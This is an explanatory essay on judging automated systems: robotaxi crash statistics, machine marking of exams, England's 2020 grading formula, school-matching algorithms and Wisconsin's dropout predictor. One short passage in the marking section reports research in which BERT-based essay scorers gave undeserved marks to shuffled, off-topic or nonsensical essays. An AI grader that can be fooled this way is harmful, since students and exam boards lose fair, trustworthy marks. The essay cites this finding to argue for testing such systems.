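Deaths are rare enough that even a dangerous fleet could go a long time without one. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how many miles a fleet would need. If the death rate is *F* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is approximately:

e^(−*Fn*)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than *F* deaths per mile, the fleet must drive enough miles without a death that a fleet with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The required number of miles, *n*, is reached when *Fn* is about 3. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so *n* is roughly 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million).

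In 2016, 275 million autonomous miles looked far out of reach. Paddock said no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million, according to Fortune (2016). Waymo had logged 271.3 million by the end of June 2026 and was driving over 4 million a week, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

However, the Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos. In San Francisco, at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo collided. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas, in August 2026, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. But the national death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless, so leaving these three out would bias the comparison.

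The IIHS data allow a rough like-for-like comparison. Human drivers in its four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by the end of June 2026, but they had been in two. If Waymo were as dangerous as the human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of it having two or fewer. This is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and the Dallas crash slightly weakened the evidence that Waymo is safer. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths.

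Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated that showing a 20% lower death rate would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which criticises the statistics behind such estimates. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. All these calculations assume that the fleet's death rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven in 2022 are weak evidence about the cars on the road now.

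### Failures that crash rates miss

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. This counts as one collision in a crash rate, and a human driver started it, but the more worrying failure was that the Cruise car moved after the impact with her underneath it. NHTSA later found that Cruise hadn't fully reported what happened. The company took its driverless cars off the road that month, and the programme never recovered.

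Other failures don't appear in crash rates because the car hits nothing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms extended, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Passing a school bus illegally endangers a child getting off, even if the car doesn't hit her. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

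In July 2026, NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, Streetsblog reports. A car that blocks an ambulance may harm a patient who is waiting for it, but that harm won't appear in crash reports. A warning doesn't show how often driverless vehicles interfere, and without comparable data on human drivers, who also block ambulances, nobody can say whether driverless cars are worse.

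The most serious restriction so far came on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo had begun carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. It paused these rides in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

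That reply may be accurate, but waiting for a collision would be a poor way to regulate cars that drive among road workers. The ban is also consistent with the IIHS result, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers in one setting without being ready for another. The IIHS result covers only surface streets, where Waymo can still operate in California.

The three cars at Burlingame also illustrate correlated error. Cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake, such as misreading a barrier. Waymo's recalls cover thousands of vehicles at once.

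Shared software also lets a company correct the whole fleet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash in May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. When passing traffic hid him, the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. By early November, Waymo had sent every car a software update for this problem. But a fix doesn't always work. The Burlingame incursion happened after Waymo had taken corrective action on construction zones.

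### People who help from a distance

A driverless Waymo can request remote assistance when it encounters something unusual. The helper advises the car but doesn't steer or brake. Unlike the driver of a Level 2 car, the helper responds only to requests, so she doesn't need to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. A stopped car can often wait for her reply, but she can't be expected to prevent a crash that is one second away.

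Remote assistance is a form of case routing, so it depends on the car recognising the cases it can't handle. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. The helper can also give bad advice, or too many cars may need help at once. CBS News reports that Waymos shut down in San Francisco during a power outage, an event of the kind that could affect much of a fleet at the same time.

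Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Streetsblog's opinion piece argues that regulators should also know what a remote helper may authorise, how the company logs each authorisation, and how quickly it can withdraw the helper's authority. That seems a reasonable minimum, but the federal crash data don't even distinguish remote assistance from remote driving.

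The crash rates above therefore describe cars with human helpers on call. They are the right figures for judging Waymo's service, but they don't show how safe the cars would be without that help.

### Other robotaxis, and trucks

Much less is known about Waymo's competitors. Amazon's Zoox was in 10 of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged reportable, which would be a good record over 20 million miles and a bad one over 1 million. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can judge its record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. This method doesn't require mileage, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

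Tesla runs a robotaxi service in Austin. In October 2026 it moved the service's closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it couldn't yet run later because the company was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, one day after the car launched in the city. Applying Waymo's crash rate to Tesla's cars would be a mistake because they use different sensors and software.

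The evidence on Waymo applies even less to driverless trucks, because they drive mostly on the freeways that the IIHS study excluded, and a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, plans to add 200 by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. It also reports that the head of a truckers' association accused the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability". Truckers have jobs to protect, but they have a point about transparency, and a company that wants to run 30,000 trucks should publish its mileage along with its crashes.

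### Why Level 2 and Level 4 are hard to compare

The Level 2 studies found no clear benefit from adding steering and speed control to cars that already had crash-avoidance features. Waymo's 68% improvement looks large by comparison, but the comparison doesn't show that removing the driver caused it.

The two sets of studies use different baselines. Cicchino compared cars with Level 2 to the same models without it, whereas IIHS compared Waymo with everyone on the road, including people in old cars with no crash-avoidance features. A Level 2 car with an average driver might also do fairly well compared with everyone on the road.

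The cars and their driving conditions also differ. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors and drive on roads the company has mapped in advance, and the company maintains the whole fleet. A private owner can use a Level 2 system with worn tyres, in heavy rain, on a road the carmaker has never checked. Some of Waymo's advantage may come from these differences, and a supervised car with the same equipment on the same streets might have some of the same advantage.

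Waymo's own fleet could provide a closer comparison, because 25 of its 89 reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the car. But Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate the supervised crash rate. Even that rate would need careful interpretation, since companies tend to use supervisors when they test new cities and new software. To measure a supervisor's effect on safety, Waymo would have to assign supervisors at random to cars with the same software on the same streets.

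## Can machines mark high-stakes exams without a human marker?

Machine and human marking should be much easier to compare than Level 2 and Level 4 cars, yet education authorities have reached opposite conclusions about letting machines mark alone. In Texas, computers mark roughly three-quarters of the written answers in the state's school tests. In England, an exam board that used AI as the only marker for such answers would break the regulator's rules.

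### How a machine arrives at a mark

In most automated scoring, trained markers first score thousands of answers to a question, and software is trained to predict their marks from the text. The exam board then tests the software on other human-marked answers. If its predictions are close enough, the software marks the rest.

Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes several versions of this. The older systems measure features of the answer, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and combine them. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

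predicted mark = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature, and each *b* is a weight that the software adjusts until its predictions fit the human marks. Even if there are 1,500 features, an expert can see how much each one counts. The designers choose which features to include. They may be tempted to include length, because it can bring the predictions closer to the human marks even though a long essay isn't necessarily a good one.

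Newer systems start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Developers can train it further on marked answers, and it learns its own features, which even experts can't easily interpret. They can also skip this training and give a general model such as GPT-4 the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and ask it for a mark.

That last method would suit English exam boards, which write new questions for every exam and rarely try them out first, so they have no marked answers to train a system on. But in the research that Williamson reviews, essay-scoring systems built for one question tend to do better than general ones. A general model may also give the same answer different marks on different occasions, even with its randomness setting at zero. Most English exam answers are handwritten, so software has to read the handwriting first. A language model used for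 this may "correct" a spelling mistake that the examiner was supposed to see.

Many systems also flag some answers for a human marker, such as those unlike anything in the training set. An answer with a predicted mark of 3.5 is worth flagging too, since it could deserve a 3 or a 4. Choosing which answers to flag is harder with language models, because the probability they assign to their output measures how likely the next word is, which is a poor guide to whether the mark is right.

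### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare a machine with a human marker is to count how often they give the same mark. This treats a gap of one mark and a gap of six as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that testing organisations commonly report, squares each gap so that large ones count for much more:

kappa = 1 − *D*/*E*

*D* is the average squared gap between the two markers' marks for the same essay. *E* is the average squared gap if you pair every mark from one marker with every mark from the other, across all essays. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

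Suppose a person and two machines each mark ten essays from 1 to 4:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Machine A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Machine A differs from the person by one mark on four essays, so *D* is 4/10, or 0.4. Machine B differs by three marks on two essays, so *D* is 18/10, or 1.8. *E* is 2.1 for both. Kappa is therefore 0.81 for Machine A and 0.14 for Machine B, although Machine B gives the same mark as the person on 80% of the essays and Machine A on 60%. Kappa is the better guide here, because Machine B gives full marks to one of the weakest essays and the lowest mark to one of the strongest.

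### Why agreement doesn't show that a mark is right

A machine can agree perfectly with human markers (a kappa of 1) and still be wrong, if the markers are wrong. If human markers are too impressed by long words, a machine trained on their marks will probably reward long words too. The two can also agree for different reasons. A person may give a high mark for a good argument, and the machine may give the same mark for length, because essays with good arguments tend to be long. Their marks will then differ for a student who argues well in half a page.

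Kappa can also be high when the machine is unfair to a small group. Suppose the machine marks 1,000 essays, with marks spread as in the table, and gives the same mark as the human marker on all but 50. If those 50 are all by students still learning English, and the machine marks each essay one point too low, kappa is still about 0.98.

Developers often aim for a machine that agrees with human markers as well as they agree with each other. A machine can meet this standard even if it is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Suppose each essay has a true mark, and human markers make random errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The average squared gap between two human markers is then 2*s*². If a machine makes no random errors but is always off by a fixed amount *b*, its average squared gap from a human marker is *s*² + *b*², so it meets the standard whenever *b* is no larger than *s*. For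 example, if *s* is one mark, a machine that marks every essay one mark too low meets the standard.

If nine people each mark one of a student's answers, their errors partly cancel out, and her total is typically off by about three marks. The machine's errors would add up, taking nine marks off her total. If this happened to everyone, the exam board could lower the pass mark to compensate, but that wouldn't work if the machine were harsh towards only one group of students.

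The same formula also covers the case where the machine is more accurate than human markers. If *b* is zero, the machine gives every essay the mark it deserves but still disagrees with human markers, because they make mistakes.

Human markers make mistakes. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body that promotes technology in exams, points out that they get tired and that their standards drift. Williamson notes that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, so exam boards often treat a senior examiner's mark as the definitive one. In England, a second person usually sees an answer only for a quality check or after a complaint. Most students now get a single, fallible marker, so a machine has to be compared with one such marker.

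The public may disagree, though. Williamson cites the argument that people tolerate random marking errors more readily than bias, because exams exist to replace favouritism. On this view, a machine that makes fewer errors than a human marker could still be less acceptable if its errors always disadvantage the same students.

### Texas and the rescored tests

The Texas Education Agency began using computers to score most written answers on its STAAR tests in December 2023. A redesign had added essays at every grade level, and the agency estimated that using only human scorers would require four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Schools and parents can ask for a rescore by a person.

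*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that the Dallas school district sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring and that 35% of the scores rose. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 rescored answers gained points. At one high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

The rescoring results don't show that the computer gets a third of essays wrong, because districts choose which tests to send and people had scored some of those tests the first time. The agency charges $50 for each score that doesn't change, which gives districts a reason to choose carefully. At that rate, Dallas's unchanged tests would have cost the district about $176,000.

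A rescore can raise a student's score but can't lower it. Suppose two equally good markers disagree on 40% of essays, and each gives the higher mark in half of those cases. Rescoring a random sample would then raise 20% of the scores, even though neither marker is at fault. Another 20% would get a lower mark the second time, but those scores wouldn't change, so nobody would know about them.

The agency's defence has a similar weakness. By the end of July 2025, rescoring had changed the scores of nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 tests across the state, and officials stressed that this was a tiny share of all tests. It was about 0.2% of the more than 3 million reading tests, but nobody had rescored about 99% of them.

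The results for third-graders, who are about eight or nine, are harder to explain away. Dallas sent in roughly 450 of their tests and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% of them by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Careful selection could explain why so many scores rose, but when two markers differ by four points, at least one has probably made a serious mistake.

A group of districts sued the state, partly over automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. The chief justice, Scott Brister, wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. That is true, but the state could find out by having several people re-mark a random sample of third-grade essays and counting the errors in both directions.

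The number of zeroes on essay questions had also alarmed the districts. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than a fault in the scoring. Both could have contributed to the zeroes, and the random sample would help to distinguish their effects.

### How Massachusetts found its error

Massachusetts tested its scoring software for longer before relying on it. *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (Massachusetts DESE, 2019) reports that the state's education department had the software rescore almost 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests after the department had reported students' results. The software met or exceeded the department's criteria on nearly all measures.

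Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how the state currently scores written answers. In grades 3 to 8, a computer gives each English essay its first score, and people check 10% of those essays. In grade 10, the computer and a person each score every essay. If the computer can't score an essay, a person does. People also score all the shorter written answers.

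In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their MCAS essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The testing contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report from September 2025, puts the number at about 1,400 out of 750,000. The department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

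The system was accurate overall, with an error rate of only about 0.2%. It is more worrying that a teacher found the fault before the department's own checks did. If people had checked a random 10% of all the essays while the fault was active, they would have seen about 140 of the wrong scores. But those would have been scattered among 75,000 checked essays, and a reader who found one strange score might have taken it for an ordinary disagreement. Monitoring averages wouldn't have helped either, because even if each of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays had lost four points, the state average would have fallen by less than 0.01 points.

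Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough. Checking 20% would double the number of wrong scores that people see, but they also need to follow up every large gap between the computer's score and a person's, even if such gaps are rare. The Grade 10 arrangement makes this easier, because a 0 from the computer next to a 6 from a person is hard to miss.

The Lowell teacher could compare the scores with what the students could normally do, much as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could compare a risk score with what a caller had told them. The state also helped by sending districts preliminary results and giving them time to report problems. Because one fault had caused all the errors, one school's report led to corrections across the state.

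Teachers and students will miss many small errors, and a student whose score is too high has little reason to complain. Teachers are also more likely to question a zero for a strong student than for a weak one who has unexpectedly written something excellent. Complaints are valuable for finding severe faults, but the department still needs its own checks to find the rest.

### Language tests

Williamson thinks automated marking is more viable when a testing organisation can use the same system repeatedly to test the same skill in similar people. The organisation can then afford to collect a lot of evidence about how well the system works. English-language tests fit this description. Automated essay scoring is well established in TOEFL, which tests English as a foreign language, and in the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school.

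The task also suits a machine better than most school exams do. Research on automated essay scoring has mostly used pieces of about 300 words, scored for writing quality rather than content. A fluent history essay can be wrong about the causes of a war, and a system that scores only the writing could not mark it down for the error.

If a language test has no human markers, specialists can still monitor its statistics, for example to see whether a question has suddenly become harder. This would reveal a fault that affected most test takers, but would probably miss one like the fault in Massachusetts, which affected about one essay in 540.

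### Ofqual's rule

Ofqual (2024) told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. One reason is that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person" (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). This definition binds exam boards, but it doesn't show that a machine would mark badly. Ofqual is also being cautious, because AI might be biased or inaccurate and might give marks that nobody can explain. Computers may still mark multiple-choice questions, since people fix the correct answers in advance.

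Ofqual's position has changed little since. Ofqual (2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 to set out how it would support safe innovation, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

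Williamson's working paper compares five ways to combine AI with human markers:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Williamson's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything and a person checks a sample | Saves the most labour | The exam board has a lot to prove, and one bad mark might mean re-marking everything |
| AI marks everything and a person reviews every mark | Produces useful data for research | It saves no time, and the reviewer may simply accept the AI's mark |
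| AI and a person mark separately, and a reviewer looks at large gaps | The person can't be swayed by the AI's mark | Large gaps may be more common for some groups of students |
| AI marks most answers and a person marks those it flags | Saves labour | Different students face slightly different standards, and the flagging may work worse for some groups |
| AI marks some criteria and a person marks others | Each can do what it does best | Students may get credit twice for the same thing |

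Massachusetts uses the first arrangement for younger students and something close to the third for grade 10. Texas also divides students' answers between computers and people, as in the fourth.

The concern about different standards in the fourth arrangement also applies to human marking, since no two examiners apply a mark scheme in exactly the same way. But students are assigned to examiners largely by chance. If the AI flags unusual writing, the same kinds of student will get a human marker every time, which could raise or lower their marks.

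The third arrangement currently seems the best fit for England. A person still marks every answer, so the AI isn't the sole marker, and students gain a second check that most don't have now. It would cost more than the present system, because the exam board would have to pay for the software and for people to review large gaps between the two marks. The second check can also fail if developers train the AI on marks from the same examiners, because both may then make the same mistake and nobody will look at the answer again.

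Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, seems open to something similar. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that he told MPs AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking.

### Language models as markers

The studies of language models that Williamson reviews reach mixed conclusions. In one, GPT-4 marked short answers about as well as expert human markers, without any extra training, and the researchers thought it could be useful for low-stakes tests. Another study, of generative AI marking a high-stakes writing test, found the evidence too weak to justify reporting the AI's scores unless people or an older scoring system also marked the essays.

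A third study, by Johnson and Zhang, found that the gap between GPT-4o's marks and human marks varied with the writer's race or ethnicity. GPT-4o was also better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score, and the researchers couldn't tell which aspects of the essays were responsible. This is a good reason to test such a model for bias before using it. But the human marks may also be biased, so the gap alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o or the human markers were fairer.

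A model trained on human marks can learn the markers' prejudices as well as their standards. A model that only follows a mark scheme avoids this, but it may have picked up other biases from training text that the exam board has never seen.

Newer models may mark better than the ones in these studies, but an exam board would still have to test each version, because a company can change its model without telling users. The e-Assessment Association cites a recent project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of answers, and passed the less certain ones to people. This is promising, but the association promotes the technology, and the figure means little unless we know how often two people would have agreed on the same answers. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) covers a speech in which Bauckham said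 AI was already cutting costs and improving accuracy elsewhere in the qualification system, but was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

Students may also learn to exploit a machine's weaknesses. Williamson cites research in which systems built on BERT, an early Google language model, were easier to fool than an older feature-based system. The BERT systems gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language, all of which a human marker would notice immediately.

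Most students won't hand in nonsense, but they may adopt a bland or flowery style if their teachers think it earns higher marks from the machine. A trial can easily miss this if the students in it expect a person to read their work. An exam board that adopts automated marking therefore can't rely on the trial's results for long. It should have people re-mark a random sample every year, and it should try to fool the system before students do.

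### Explaining and challenging a mark

Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, argues that even a technically perfect marking system would fail if people didn't understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes. Even experts can't easily explain why a language model gave a particular mark, so he thinks students would find it harder to challenge their marks. Williamson adds that an exam board might struggle to show that a mark was based on the whole answer and not just the first half. Asking the model to explain a mark doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may not reflect how it produced the mark.

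Some researchers reply that requiring a full explanation of a machine's marks is a double standard, since nobody can fully explain how a human examiner reaches a mark either. Williamson sets out a counterargument from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who says that institutions make up for the limits of individual people. Exam boards, for instance, train their examiners and monitor their marks. This is a fair description of human marking, but an exam board could also monitor a machine by having it mark the same test answers every morning, which a human examiner would find tedious.

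I also doubt that a student needs to know how the machine arrived at her mark to challenge it. She needs someone who understands the subject to read her answer and explain what it deserves under the mark scheme. A stronger objection is that the public may not trust machine marking even if it is accurate, especially after the reaction to England's algorithm-based grades in 2020.

Texas offers human rescores, but they aren't equally available to everyone. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas school where seven students went from failing to passing after a rescore, said that families there were unlikely to risk $50 on one. Most of those families have low incomes, and the seven students got their rescores because the district took the risk for them. A fairer system would automatically send every test just below the pass mark to a human marker.

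## What happened when grades, admissions and discipline were automated?

Essay-marking software works from something the student has written, but in 2020 England calculated its A-level grades, which decide most university places, without any exam work. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic and told Ofqual to find another way to award grades.

### How England calculated its grades

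Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students. It expected the rankings to be more reliable, because people are better at comparing students than at predicting grades, and teachers tend to be optimistic.

For large classes, the formula used only the rankings. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through an example school with 35 students in a subject. This is how the formula decided how many of them would get a B or better:

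1. Take the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, when 42.7% of its students got a B or better.
2. Use the national link between GCSEs (exams at 16) and A-levels to predict the share for those past students (38.3%) and for this year's (43.7%).
3. Add the difference to the school's past result, scaled down because only 89% of this year's students have GCSE results on record: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
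4. Apply this share to the ranking. It comes to 16.6 students out of 35, so the top 17 get a B or better.
5. Adjust the grade boundaries across the country to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction.

Before that last adjustment, the student ranked 35th of 35 in the example gets a U, a failing grade, though her teachers may have expected her to pass. The formula predicted that about 3% of the school's students would fail, which rounds to one student in a group of 35.

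Ofqual thought it indefensible to treat very small classes this way, because a handful of past results says little about this year's students. It measured class size with a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number:

size = 1 / (0.5/*this year's students* + 0.5/*past students*)

Students got their teachers' grades if their school's size was below 5, the formula's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two if it was in between. A school with 8 students that year and 24 over the previous three years had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30%.

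The teachers had been generous, and their grades would have put 37.7% of A-level results at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. The formula reduced that share to 27.6%. It lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2% of them.

Every type of school did better than in 2019, but some gained far more than others:

| Type of school or college | A or above in 2019 | A or above in 2020, as calculated | Change in percentage points |
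|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The exemption for small classes probably explains much of this, since independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones. The exemption also favoured some subjects. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough students to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8% in psychology. According to the report's executive summary, Ofqual's own analyses found no evidence of bias against any demographic group, but students at large colleges had little reason to be reassured by this.

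On 17 August, four days after students received their A-level results, the authorities abandoned the calculated grades. Students got the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### Was the formula to blame?

Much of the damage came from the target the algorithm had to meet, though many people blamed the algorithm itself. Ministers had directed Ofqual to keep overall results similar to past years as far as possible. Getting from the teachers' grades to the final national totals required a net cut of about 41 grade steps for every 100 grades. A human panel that had to reach the same totals without lowering any grade by more than one step would have had to lower at least 41% of the grades, compared with the 39% that the formula lowered.

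The formula is more clearly at fault for which students' grades it lowered. Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports critics' complaint that it penalised students at schools with poor past results. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had ever got an A* could hardly get one, even if her teachers ranked her first. An examiner could have read her coursework and made an exception, but nobody looked at any student's work before the results went out. The results would have been just as unfair if a clerk had applied the same formula with a calculator, so the problem was a rigid rule with no one to make exceptions.

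Ofqual had tested the formula on 2019 results and found it about as accurate as ordinary marking, but the test assumed that schools would rank their students correctly, which nobody could check. In most subjects, the formula was within one grade for more than 90% of students, but a student can lose her university place over one grade.

Using the teachers' grades instead was unfair in a different way, since it disadvantaged students at stricter schools. Ofqual had standardised grades mainly because some schools had been more generous than others. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* expresses concern that public bodies will now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash. That would be a pity, because a model could have helped to find schools whose grades looked implausible, and people could then have examined the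 evidence for individual students.

### An algorithm that assigns school places

Many cities let an algorithm decide which school a child attends, and no official approves the individual placements. The usual method is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Families rank schools, and schools rank children by set priorities, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby. A lottery breaks ties.

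Suppose three schools have one place each:

| Students' choices, best first | Schools' priorities, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ana: North, Oak, Park | North: Cara, Ben, Ana |
| Ben: North, Park, Oak | Oak: Ana, Cara, Ben |
| Cara: Oak, North, Park | Park: Ana, Ben, Cara |

Each student applies to her first choice. A school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Acceptance is "deferred" because the school can drop that student if someone with higher priority applies later.

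| Round | New applications | Provisional places | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to North, Cara to Oak | Ben at North, Cara at Oak | Ana |
| 2 | Ana to Oak | Ben at North, Ana at Oak | Cara |
| 3 | Cara to North | Cara at North, Ana at Oak | Ben |
| 4 | Ben to Park | Cara at North, Ana at Oak, Ben at Park | Nobody |

Everyone gets their second choice. Ben prefers North, but Cara has higher priority there. In general, no student loses a place she wanted to someone with lower priority at that school.

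Students also can't gain by lying about their preferences, as long as they can list as many schools as they like. Until 2005, Boston used a different method, in which schools gave places permanently to students who had ranked them first. Under that method, Ben would get North and Cara would get Oak in the first round, leaving Ana with Park even though she had the highest priority at Oak. She would have done better to pretend Oak was her first choice.

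New York City adopted deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003. The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, who helped design the new system, reported that in its first year about 3,000 students were assigned to a school they hadn't listed, down from about 30,000 the year before.

England's grading formula and deferred acceptance both decided thousands of cases without human approval, but people object to them for different reasons. The formula estimated the grade each student would have got, and the estimate could be wrong. Deferred acceptance makes no claim about a student's character or future performance. It applies a published rule to students' stated choices and schools' priorities, so anyone with the lists can check the result by hand. Parents can still object to the policy behind the priorities, for instance because it favours families who can afford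 to live near a good school. If a school sets its priorities by test scores or interviews, parents can also object that it misjudged their child.

### Where school matching still fails families

A family can rank schools honestly and still not get a place if its list is too short. Felipe Arteaga and colleagues (2022) studied school choice in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that families underestimated this risk. When the system warned families whose lists were risky, 22% of them added schools, which cut those families' risk of going unplaced by 58%. Families therefore need to know their chances of getting a place, as well as that they can safely rank schools honestly.

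The result can also look wasteful. In the example, Ana has Oak but prefers North, and Cara has North but prefers Oak, so both would be happier if they swapped. But Ben also wanted North and had higher priority there than Ana, so a swap would be unfair to him. In Amsterdam, parents went to court in 2015 for the right to swap places and lost. Banning swaps protects students like Ben, but the ban is hard to explain to two families who would both gain from a swap.

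An algorithm can't create more places at good schools. San Francisco's school board voted in 2018 to replace its student assignment system after years of complaints. Samantha Robertson and colleagues (2021) found that parents had struggled with a confusing and unpredictable process, and that the system hadn't achieved the district's goal of more diverse schools.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

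From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used software to predict which middle-school students would fail to graduate from high school on time. The software used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and race. Schools got a list that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Staff decided how to respond, so this was intermediate automation.

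Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the software ranked the one who didn't as riskier about 80% of the time.

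The ranking was therefore fairly good, but most of the students with a red label graduated on time. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), one former student said that calling children high risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". The scores also differed by race. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would have put White students ahead of non-White students who needed help just as much.

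To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off for high risk. These students were nearly identical, but only those on one side got the red label. The label seemed to raise the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise, so it may have helped a lot or not at all. The comparison doesn't measure the label's effect on students far from the cut-off, including those at the greatest risk.

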